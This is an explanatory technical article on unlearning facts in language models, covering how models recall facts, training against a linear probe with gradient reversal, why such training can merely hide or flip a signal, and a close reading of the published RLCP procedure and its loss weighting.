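# Unlearning facts in language models by gradient reversal in deep layers, and testing whether they are gone

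## How a language model holds a fact, and what removing it would mean

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word in a text. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities and store many facts that nobody entered by hand. Given "Paris is located in", a typical model continues with "France". A factual association is a learned link between a subject (Paris) and an attribute (France). Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

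People want to remove information from models because models learn personal data, copyrighted text, facts that later become outdated and knowledge that could help someone do harm. European data-protection law motivated early work in the field because, on a common but disputed reading, a person's right to have data erased may extend to models trained on that data (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024).

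A language model has no separate record of each fact that could be deleted like a row in a database. One approach to removing a fact, gradient reversal, trains the model so that a small classifier can no longer read the fact from the model's internal numbers. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, applied it to 15 city-country facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, until the classifier did no better than chance. That doesn't settle whether the facts had left the model, which depends on what it means for a model to hold a fact.

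### One prompt, layer by layer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word in the prompt "Paris is located in" is one token. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). GPT-2 XL, an older model used in much of the research on recall, has 48. A token's hidden state is the vector the model holds for it after a given layer.

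Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: it consists of several heads, and each head adds to a token's hidden state a weighted mix of content from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward part, usually known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, so that for token *i* and layer *l*

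h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where *a* is the attention output and *m* the MLP output. What an early layer writes therefore stays in the sum for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token, "in", by a matrix that yields one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. "France" might get 0.9, with the rest spread over "the", "Europe" and thousands of others.

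Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Paris" cannot depend on the later words "is located in". It is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the country, the river or the mayor. If the answer is to come from that state, the state has to encode many attributes of Paris at once.

### How the attribute reaches the last token

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found the decisive hidden states by damage and repair, a method they named causal tracing. They ran the model three times on each prompt. The clean run recorded every hidden state. The corrupted run added random noise to the vectors of the subject, which usually cost the model the right answer. The third run kept the noise but put back a single clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. The gain from that repair is the state's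 indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention had a larger effect at the end of the prompt. In the example, the model needs what the middle MLP layers do at "Paris" to produce "France" at "in".

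Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then traced how the information reaches the last token. In GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, they blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right attribute by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. To see what the subject's hidden state contains, they fed it to the output matrix as if it were the final hidden state. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. Switching off the early MLP layers lowered that share by about 88%, while switching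 off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

Recall takes roughly three steps. Early MLP layers enrich the hidden state at "Paris" with many things about Paris, including France. The relation, "is located in", then reaches the last token, "in". Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the matching attribute from the enriched state and add it at that last token. Geva and colleagues saw this final step in 68.2% of their GPT-2 queries. The heads do more than copy, since the right attribute ranked, on average, around thousandth among all words in the subject's own state. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 (39.3% in GPT-J), some attention head had the link from subject to attribute in its own weights. The weights that link Paris to France can therefore be in the MLP layers and in the heads that extract the attribute.

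Later work complicates this picture. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. After "is located in", such a head would make place names more likely whichever city came first. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise the current view that several mechanisms at several tokens add up to the answer. Blocking one of these mechanisms therefore leaves the others working.

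Model families also differ in which layers matter for recalling facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models. GPT and most LLaMA models behaved as described, but in Qwen models the earliest attention layers mattered as well. One test seemed to contradict this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disabling the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced that effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP. Choe and colleagues attributed this to attention's ability to route around a blocked layer, and blocking several layers outright did produce a clear drop. The safest interpretation is that early MLP and early attention layers both contribute to recall in Qwen. If that holds for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a classifier at layer 20 of 24, where Peng and colleagues placed theirs, reads the result of recall well after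 many of the weights that produce it.

### Training, editing and where a fact sits

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. For the Paris prompt, the usual loss is −ln P(France), which is about 0.1 if the model gives "France" a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little against its entry in the gradient makes "France" more likely, and training repeats such steps a very large number of times over a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from a trained model and uses a small set of examples. The crudest form of unlearning reverses the direction of the steps, moving the weights along the gradient to make "France" less likely.

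Changing a model's answer by editing one layer does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. Meng and colleagues used their editing method, ROME, to rewrite a single MLP layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris, and they treated the success of such edits as part of their evidence for where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Causal tracing located many of those facts outside the layers that are normally edited, but edits to the usual layers still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Results were similar when the aim was to erase a fact.

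*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extends this point, though for truthfulness in general rather than single facts. Wang and Veitch computed the best possible edit at 16 attention heads that a classifier had identified as carrying truthfulness, and it worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The best edits at 16 random heads often worked as well. Of 24 randomly chosen heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their own.

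*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME edits score much lower when tested on synonyms, or on the same relation stated in reverse, than on the edited wording. After an edit makes a model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", its other outputs about Canada may be unchanged. A successful edit shows that the edited layer can affect the output, but not that the fact is stored there, let alone only there.

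### What to forget, what to keep, and how to read a hidden state

An unlearning method needs two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples whose content the model should lose, such as "Paris is located in" and its paraphrases. The retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, such as "Tokyo is located in" and "Marseille is located in". The Marseille prompt has the same answer as the Paris prompt, so without it a method could pass by making the word "France" unlikely everywhere.

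To find out whether a fact is present inside the model, researchers use a linear probe, a classifier that reads a property from a hidden state by weighted sums alone. One collects the hidden state at a fixed layer and token for many prompts about cities, labels each state with the right country, and fits the weights. For a hidden state with numbers x(1) to x(M), the score of country *c* is

score(c) = b(c) + W(c,1)·x(1) + … + W(c,M)·x(M)

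and the country with the highest score is the probe's answer. If the probe picks France from the state at "in", the information was there in a simple form.

But a probe's own weights can also hold the fact. If its training data include Paris with the label France, the probe only has to detect that the city is Paris and can then supply the country from its own weights. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by requiring, in its definition of knowledge, that whatever scores the answers was not fitted on the fact being tested.

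### Three levels at which a fact can be absent

A fact can be missing from the output, from the hidden states or from the weights.

A fact is absent from the output if, for example, the model no longer answers "France" when someone asks where Paris is. The hidden states can still contain the fact. Unlearning might change only the last layer, so that it subtracts whatever makes "France" more likely. The early layers would still enrich "Paris", attention would still carry the attribute to "in", and a probe at layer 20 would still read France easily.

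A fact deleted from a model's output can still be recoverable from its intermediate hidden states. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) deleted facts with editing methods such as ROME, then passed the intermediate hidden states through the output matrix. They recovered the deleted answer 38% of the time, counting a success whenever it was among 20 candidates. This is easier than identifying the answer outright, but 20 candidates would be enough for someone looking for a phone number. When they changed the edit to target intermediate states too, the recovery rate fell to 2.4%. Rephrasing the question also brought deleted answers back 29% of the time, so even a test of the model's output needs more than one wording.

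The gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs exists even in models that have not undergone unlearning. Using about 1,700 questions and three open models, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked answers better than the models' own output probabilities did, by a relative margin of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

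A fact can also be absent from the hidden states while the weights still hold it. Meng and colleagues treat an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values. A certain pattern in the hidden state at "Paris" is the key, and the layer responds by adding the value, which includes France. Suppose that unlearning shifts an earlier layer slightly, so that the pattern at "Paris" no longer fits the key. The layer then doesn't add the value to the running sum, and no probe at any layer will find it there. The value is still in the weights, and a little fine-tuning that undoes the shift may bring it back. Relearning tests are based on this idea. Real experiments usually show a narrower absence than this example, because a probe covers one layer, one token position and one kind of classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that in their own result the information may persist in other layers or in a form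 that a linear probe cannot read.

A fact is removed only when nobody could recover it from the model's weights. Anything less is suppression, which keeps the model from outputting the fact or a probe from reading it. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" only for outputs, but a fact that is merely hidden from a probe is also still in the weights. None of the levels concerns text in the prompt, so a model with no trace of the fact in its weights can still answer correctly if the prompt contains "Paris is in France".

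### The retrained model as yardstick

No one can confirm that a fact is gone by inspecting a model's billion weights, so the usual standard is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained from the start without the forget set. Removal has succeeded if the two cannot be told apart. Researchers often call this the gold standard, though retraining today's largest models can be prohibitively expensive. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because leaving out examples does not guarantee the absence of the information they convey. If every sentence that places Paris in France were removed, the training text would still mention that the French president lives in Paris and that the Tour de France finishes there. A retrained model might well answer "France" when asked which country Paris is in. The comparison therefore tests whether the forget set has left anything behind,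 which is not always the same as testing whether the model lacks the fact.

Benchmarks avoid the cost of retraining from scratch by inventing the facts. *TOFU* (2024) uses 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions about each. In its smallest task, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes it, the forget set is 40 questions about two of the authors. Since no earlier training text mentions these authors, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the retain set alone cheaply produces a proper reference. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still scores its method this way, with a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference produce the same distribution of outputs. This test compares the models at the first of the three levels, so a model that had only suppressed what it learned about the two authors could pass. The Paris fact lacks even a cheap reference, because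 the model learned it in pretraining from countless sentences that nobody has listed.

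## How gradient reversal trains a model against a probe

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal for image classifiers that have to handle a kind of picture for which they have no labelled examples.

Computer-generated images of house numbers, for example, come with labels automatically, while someone has to label photographs of real ones by hand. A network trained only on the generated images learns features peculiar to them, which makes it less accurate on the photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted features that helped the network read digits but did not reveal which data set an image came from. They added a second classifier that predicted the data set from the features, and trained the network to make those predictions less accurate. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 86.7% to 90.5%, compared with 92.4% for a network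 trained on labelled photographs. The method failed when the labelled images were plain handwritten digits and the targets were photographed house numbers.

Applying this to facts means hiding the country instead of the data set. A linear probe trained alongside the model, called the training probe, replaces the second classifier, and a loss that preserves the model's other behaviour replaces the digit-reading loss.

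### The objective and the reversal layer

Let θ be the model's weights and φ the probe's. L_keep is the loss on whatever the model should still do, and L_probe is the probe's loss, −ln of the probability it gives to the right country. The objective is

min over θ, max over φ:  L_keep(θ) − λ · L_probe(θ, φ)

The probe's weights φ appear only in the last term, which has a minus sign, so maximising over φ makes the probe's loss small. Minimising over the model's weights θ makes the same loss large while keeping L_keep small, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training should end at a saddle point, where changing θ alone cannot lower the objective and changing φ alone cannot raise it.

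Standard software only moves weights down a loss. It finds the gradient by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time. Ganin and Lempitsky's trick was to insert a gradient reversal layer between the hidden state and the probe. The layer has no weights of its own, and it follows two rules:

forward: R(h) = h
backward: dR/dh = −λ · I

where I is the identity matrix. On the way forward the probe receives the hidden state unchanged. On the way back, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the model. No real function has both properties, but a programmer can specify the two rules separately. One then trains everything on the plain sum L_keep + L_probe. With step size μ, the updates are

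- weights up to the probed layer: θ ← θ − μ · (∂L_keep/∂θ − λ · ∂L_probe/∂θ)
- weights after the probed layer: θ ← θ − μ · ∂L_keep/∂θ
- probe weights: φ ← φ − μ · ∂L_probe/∂φ

With a probe at layer 20 of 24, layers 21 to 24 get no push from the probe at all.

The probe's loss should be added to the rest of the training loss, because the reversal layer already flips the sign of the gradient that reaches the model. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the longer account of the method, gives the right update rules but prints a combined loss with both the reversal layer and a minus sign. Implementing that formula literally would train the probe to fail and the model to make the probe's task easier.

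### One step by hand

The smallest possible example has one model weight, w, and one probe weight, v. The input is x = 1 and the hidden state is h = w · x. The probe's probability for label 1 is sigmoid(v · h), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Start with w = v = 1, λ = 1 and a true label of 1:

probability = sigmoid(1) = 0.731
loss = −ln 0.731 = 0.313
gradient for v = (0.731 − 1) · h = −0.269
gradient for w = (0.731 − 1) · v · x = −0.269

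With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises v to 1.027. Without the reversal layer, w would rise by the same amount, but the layer flips the sign of the gradient for w, so w falls to 0.973. The probe's probability barely changes because the larger v almost exactly offsets the smaller w.

We can add a second input, x = −1 with label 0. By symmetry, it produces the same two gradients, so averaging over both inputs doesn't change the arithmetic. If x = 1 represents a French city and x = −1 a German one, w measures how strongly the hidden state separates them. At w = 0, both cities have the hidden state 0, so no probe could distinguish them.

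Over the next steps w keeps falling and v keeps rising. After 10 steps w is 0.69 and v is 1.24; after 23 steps they are 0.05 and 1.43. Training would ideally stop here, with w close to zero. But the push on w is proportional to v, which is now near its peak, so one step moves w by about 0.07, compared with 0.027 at the start. Step 24 takes w to −0.016, and w keeps falling after that.

Training has now reversed the sign of the signal instead of removing it. French cities have negative states and German cities have positive ones. The probe's weight is still positive, so it gets every city wrong. Its accuracy is 0%, but a probe with a negative weight would score 100%. Accuracy well below chance, which is 50% here, therefore indicates that the information is still there.

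About 24 steps later, v also passes zero. The probe then reads the flipped signal correctly, and the reversed gradient starts to push w back up towards zero and then past it.

### Why the contest can go round in circles

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) analysed this game between two numbers in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* as the simplest case of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They proved that with infinitely small steps, w² + v² stays constant, so the pair circles (0, 0) for ever. When both weights are updated at the same time in finite steps, as above, the pair spirals outward at any step size. In the example, the first circuit takes roughly 150 steps and ends about 17% further from the centre than it began. When Mescheder et al. updated the two weights in turn, they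 saw stable cycles and no sign of convergence.

Nothing damps the circling. Even when w is exactly zero, nothing pulls v to zero, so the next disturbance sets both moving again. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a penalty on the slope of the classifier restores convergence near the equilibrium. The slope of a linear probe is v, so here the penalty amounts to weight decay, which shrinks the probe's weights a little at every step. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) derives the same circling and the same remedy for a newer loss.

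A real network has many weights and also has to keep L_keep low, which may supply some friction. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, studied the reversal layer assuming such friction. They found that gradient descent settles only if the step size stays below a bound, and that the bound shrinks as the circling gets stronger relative to the friction. To fix this, they evaluated the gradient twice per step and averaged the results. In a transfer from rendered to real images, this raised the original method's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With the same change, a more recent variant peaked after 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500, with accuracy 3.5 points higher. In their tests on digits, Adam, a popular choice for training language models, was the least stable of the standard optimisers.

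### The slow start

Ganin and Lempitsky did not apply the reversed gradient at full strength from the beginning. In place of a fixed λ they used a factor, here α, that depends on the fraction p of training already done:

α = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

| p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

α starts at 0 and increases during training to suppress the probe's noisy early signal. A new probe has random weights, so its gradient pushes the hidden state in directions that have little to do with the country. Reversing that gradient would disturb the model without hiding the country. At α = 0 the probe learns without affecting the model, and by the time α is large, the probe's gradient follows directions that do carry information about the country.

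This works only if the schedule does not affect the probe's own training. Ganin and colleagues state that α scales only the gradient that reaches the feature layers, while the classifier trains on the full gradient throughout. If α also scaled the probe's gradient, the probe would learn most slowly when it has the most to learn.

α passes three quarters when a fifth of training is done, so the start is not very slow. Ganin and Lempitsky also note that they never tuned the schedule. Peng and colleagues use the same formula for facts in a language model, but their starting point is different because the hidden states already encode the country well and only the probe is new. Training the probe alone until it predicts the country reliably, then switching on the reversal, would serve the same purpose as the schedule more directly.

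### The end state, and how training misses it

Ideally, the hidden state ends up carrying no information about the country. No probe can then do better than guessing from how common each country is. With ten equally common countries, such a probe is right 10% of the time and its loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. Chance accuracy depends on the data. If 40% of the prompts are about French cities, a probe that always answers "France" is right 40% of the time.

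A training probe at chance does not establish that the information is gone, because the probe may be too weak or may lag behind the model. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used a reversal layer to hide tweet writers' race, gender or age from a network that classified tweets. When the network was trained to classify tweets by sentiment, the training classifier's accuracy on race stayed around the chance level of 50%, and was 49.0% after 50 rounds. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%, probably because the network was no longer changing. Without reversal, such a classifier reached 64.5%. Reversal helped much less for gender, lowering accuracy from 60.1% to 58.5%. Larger classifiers, a larger λ and several classifiers at once all reduced the leakage somewhat,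 but none eliminated it.

One way to keep the probe from lagging behind the model is to train it fully before each model update. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its training objective, which penalises a language model according to what an already optimised probe can recover. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) alternates between training a classifier until it stops improving and training the model against the frozen classifier. Easley and Farquhar report, without giving figures, that this worked better for unlearning than a reversal layer.

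Easley and Farquhar suspect that small gradients are the problem. When the probe classifies an example with near certainty, the example produces almost no gradient, even though its representation most needs to change. In the small example with w = v = 3, the probe assigns 99.99% probability to the correct label, and a step moves w by only 0.00004, compared with 0.027 from w = v = 1. But this can hardly be the whole explanation, because the loss they use instead, the classifier's probability itself, also flattens out near certainty. Ganin and Lempitsky had already tried a loss with swapped labels, which gives stronger gradients early on, and saw no significant improvement.

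Training a model against a probe can leave the fact in place, even if the probe is well trained. The gradient that reaches the hidden state always lies along the probe's weights, so it does not remove a copy of the signal in a direction where those weights are zero. The type of probe also affects how much is found, as Reisizadeh and colleagues show with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes hidden states towards a random vector. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, a model treated with RMU scored 31.2%, while models treated with two rival methods scored 41.6% and 42.5%. Earlier linear probes had also found little in the RMU model's layers. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a decoder at each layer to write out full answers, and tested it on questions it had not trained on. These decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two.

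They therefore train against such decoders at several layers at once. On questions about invented authors, this gave the lowest leakage of the methods they compared, but the model still leaked information. Over 64 sampled answers per question, the leakage score was 73.7, down from 84.3 before unlearning.

The model can also defeat the probe by destroying too much information. If every prompt produces the same hidden state, that state reveals neither the country nor anything else about the prompt. L_keep is meant to prevent this, but it protects only what its examples cover. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, accuracy on the main task fell by two to three points in three of the four settings, and with λ above 5 it never rose above 50%. The same problem appears in work on images. *Discriminative Radial Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes damage to the features that separate one class from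 another, and *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that the training over-penalises all but the few strongest directions in the features.

If the fact to be unlearned is that Paris is in France, a probe can predict the country from information that identifies the city. Gradient reversal can therefore defeat the probe by hiding which city the prompt names, but the model needs that information for every other question about Paris.

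Partial success is also less useful here than in the original application. An image classifier that retains some trace of the data set is only slightly less accurate on the new images, but if some trace of a fact survives unlearning, someone may be able to recover the fact from it.

### Why this is not gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, the crude method of moving the weights so as to make "France" less likely, also flips a sign. But it acts on the loss at the model's output and involves no probe:

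θ ← θ + μ · ∂(−ln P(France))/∂θ

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that this loss has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of "France" from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss from 4.6 to 9.2. Training can reduce the probability by lowering the score of "France" or by raising the scores of other words, so continued training can ruin the model's output in general.

Gradient reversal can raise a fully trained probe's average loss only up to a limit, because the probe can always predict the class frequencies. With ten equally common countries, that limit is 2.30. If the probe has not yet adapted to the model's changes, its loss can exceed the limit. In the two-weight example, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69, but when w = −1 reverses the signal and v is still 1, the loss is 1.31.

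Gradient ascent can remove a fact from the output while leaving it in the hidden states, and Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, gradient reversal can make a probe at layer 20 fail on the state at "in" while a later attention layer still retrieves "France" from the state at "Paris". Peng and colleagues combine the two methods by training with both the reversed gradient from the probe and a term that lowers the probability of the right answer.

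## The published procedure for facts, step by step

Peng and colleagues designed the Regenerative Logic-Core Protocol (RLCP) to test the hypothesis that a language model stores facts and general reasoning skills in the same weights, so forgetting some facts should leave more room for reasoning. The trained model should therefore fail to recall a fact from memory but still use that fact when the prompt supplies it.

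### The model, the probe and the prompts

The model is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the version of Qwen2.5-0.5B tuned to follow instructions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) lists the same 24 layers for this version, with a hidden state of 896 numbers. A probe at layer 20 therefore has four layers after it, or three if one counts layers from zero, as much code does.

An engineer starts with two copies of this model, trains one, and keeps the other frozen as a reference for how the model answered before unlearning. The training probe receives the trained copy's hidden state after layer 20 through a gradient reversal layer. If the 15 facts involve 15 different countries, the probe has 15 × 896 weights plus 15 constants, or 13,455 numbers, compared with about 490 million in the model.

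Each fact needs a pair of prompts. For Paris they might be:

- without context: "Paris is located in"
- with context: "Paris is located in France. Paris is located in"

The model can complete the first prompt only from memory, but it can complete the second by copying "France" from the preceding sentence. RLCP is meant to preserve this ability to copy from context.

The second prompt doesn't isolate copying. Its context states the true country, so a model that still stores the fact can answer correctly without using the context. A false context, such as "Paris is located in Japan", would distinguish copying from recall, because only a model that uses the context would answer "Japan".

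### One update

A single update of RLCP takes a batch of four facts and goes roughly as follows.

1. Run the four prompts without context through the trained copy. Pass the hidden states after layer 20 through the reversal layer to the probe, and compute the probe's loss.
2. Run the same prompts through the reference, and measure how far the trained copy's output probabilities have moved from the reference's.
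3. From the trained copy's output in step 1, compute the cross-entropy of the right country, which is −ln of its probability.
4. Run the four prompts with context through the trained copy, and compute the cross-entropy of the right country there too.
5. Add the four quantities with fixed weights, find the gradient by backpropagation and change the weights.

Step 2 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one token position it is

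KL = sum over all words of P_ref(word) · ln( P_ref(word) / P(word) )

where P_ref is the reference's probability and P the trained copy's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows without limit as the trained copy gives up on a word that the reference considers possible. The reference never changes, so its outputs for 15 fixed prompts need computing only once.

The total that the software minimises is

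total = 2.0 · L_probe + 1.0 · L_context + 5.0 · KL − 0.5 · L_recall

L_context is the cross-entropy with context, and L_recall is the cross-entropy without it. The probe term has a plus sign because the reversal layer already flips the sign of its gradient.

| Term | Weight | Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe loss, with reversed gradient | 2.0 | without context | hide the country from a linear probe at layer 20 |
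| Context-answering loss | 1.0 | with context | keep the model able to read the country from the prompt |
| KL divergence to the reference | 5.0 | without context | keep the output close to the original model's |
| Negative cross-entropy | 0.5 | without context | make the right country less likely as an answer |

The four loss weights are hard to compare because the probe loss acts on a hidden state and the other three losses act on output probabilities. A weight of 2.0 on the probe loss doubles both the reversed gradient that reaches the model and the ordinary gradient that trains the probe. With plain gradient descent, the probe then learns twice as fast, but with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, the factor makes almost no difference to the probe.

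The probe's gradient skips layers 21 to 24, but it may still reach the output step. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the 0.5B model ties its embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to look up a vector for each input token and to score the possible output tokens. If training updates that matrix, the probe's gradient changes the output step directly.

Fifteen facts in batches of four make three full batches and one batch of three. Over 50 epochs, or passes through the data, this gives 200 updates, or 150 if the code drops the incomplete batch. Training uses each fact at most 50 times. The reversal strength α is already 0.10 after one epoch, so a probe that starts from random weights gets very little training before the reversed gradients start changing the model to increase the probe's loss.

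The four terms also don't all take effect at the first update. The trained copy is still identical to the reference, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. α is also zero, so only the context-answering loss and the negative cross-entropy change the model. The KL term starts to counteract these changes once the copy's output differs from the reference's.

### What the printed algorithm leaves unclear

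The update that Peng and colleagues print changes only the model's weights, whereas Ganin and Lempitsky also include a separate update for the probe.

If the probe never learned, the model could raise the probe's loss without hiding anything from a newly trained probe. Suppose v is fixed at 1 in the earlier example with one model weight w and one probe weight v. Then w falls from 1 through zero and keeps falling, because the probe never adapts. After 200 steps of size 0.1, w is about −16. The two groups of cities have swapped sides and are about 16 times as far apart as at the start. The fixed probe would score 0%, but any newly trained probe would tell the groups apart perfectly.

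The most likely explanation is that the code trains both the model and the probe, and the printed line is shorthand. But someone who reimplements RLCP from the text has to supply the missing update and choose the probe's learning rate and the number of probe steps per model step. These choices affect whether the probe can keep up with changes in the model.

The other gap is that the stated objective omits the negative cross-entropy, which the algorithm includes with a weight of 0.5. This looks more serious than the missing probe update, because the negative cross-entropy is the only term that directly lowers the probability of the right answer. Whether the omission matters depends on the KL term.

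### Two terms that pull against each other

For the prompt "Paris is located in", the KL term keeps the probability of the model's answer close to the reference, while the negative cross-entropy term lowers it. The published weights on the two terms determine where they balance.

Suppose the answer is a single token, "France". Let p be the probability that the reference gives it and q the probability that the trained copy gives it. The softmax function has a convenient gradient: raising the score of "France" by a small amount changes the weighted KL term at a rate of 5(q − p), and changes the weighted negative cross-entropy at a rate of 0.5(1 − q). The two terms balance where these rates add up to zero:

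5(q − p) + 0.5(1 − q) = 0
q = (5p − 0.5) / 4.5

If the reference gives "France" a probability of 0.9, then q = 4.0 / 4.5 = 0.89, so the fact is almost fully retained. All the other words become about 11% more likely, raising their combined probability from 0.10 to 0.11.

| Reference probability p | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance point q | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |

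So the two output terms erase only answers that the model barely knew. For an answer with p = 0.9, the balance is also stable. If something else lowered q to 0.07, the KL term would push it back up with a strength of 4.15, while the negative cross-entropy would push it down with a strength of 0.47.

This calculation is based on the printed formulas, not on measurements from training. It leaves out the probe and the context-answering term, and it treats the output for one prompt as able to change independently of everything else. It also uses the KL divergence in the direction defined above, which is the direction that PyTorch's standard function, *KLDivLoss*, computes when the reference is the target.

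If the KL term does have a strength of 5.0 at the answer token, the discrepancy between objective and algorithm matters very little. The KL term alone would put the balance at q = p = 0.9, and including the omitted negative cross-entropy moves it only to 0.89. In that case, something else must cause the forgetting.

The probe term is one candidate, but it applies to the hidden state at layer 20, not the answer. A model can satisfy both this term and the KL term if the probe fails at "in" while a later layer still retrieves "France" from the state at "Paris". Under the printed weights, this solution has a lower combined loss than one that also removes the fact from the output. Two hundred updates may not be enough to find it, and the probe's gradient may damage earlier steps of recall during training. But in that case forgetting would be a side effect of stopping training early, and more training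 could restore the answer.

### How averaging can weaken the KL term

The other possible explanation is that the KL term's effective weight is much lower than 5.0, because the way the code averages many values into a single loss changes that weight.

The KL divergence sums a term for every vocabulary entry at every token position. PyTorch's "batchmean" setting adds up these terms and divides by the size of the data's first dimension. If that dimension is the number of prompts, the answer token keeps its full weight of 5.0. If the code has first joined the tokens of all prompts into one long list, "batchmean" divides by the number of tokens, which leaves each token with only a fraction of its weight. The default setting, "mean", divides by the total number of elements, vocabulary included, and does not give the true KL divergence, according to the PyTorch documentation. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a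 vocabulary of 151,936 entries, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), so the default would reduce a weight of 5.0 to about 0.00003 before any division by the number of tokens.

PyTorch averages cross-entropy only over targets not marked as ignored. Fine-tuning code often marks the prompt as ignored, so only the answer token counts. The negative cross-entropy then keeps its full weight of 0.5, while the KL term is spread over the whole prompt.

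For an effective KL weight k, the balance point becomes

q = (k·p − 0.5) / (k − 0.5)

as long as k·p is above 0.5. Below that, no balance exists and training drives q towards zero.

| How the code averages the KL term | Effective weight k | q, for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Per prompt, tokens added up | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| Over 5 tokens | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Over 8 tokens | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Over 9 tokens or more | 0.56 or less | 0 |
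| Over the vocabulary | 0.00003 | 0 |

The fact is nearly intact after training with a five-token prompt and gone with a nine-token one. An Instruct model's chat format, with its markers and standard opening message, adds more than nine tokens by itself. Whether the code applies this format, a small detail that few people would think to report, could therefore determine whether RLCP's output terms make the model forget the fact at all.

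A weak KL term does less to keep the rest of the output unchanged. Without the term, the negative cross-entropy is plain gradient ascent, and the loss has no lower bound. Under the default setting, the ascent term would be about 15,000 times as strong as the KL term, and the context-answering loss would be the only output term left to keep the model working.

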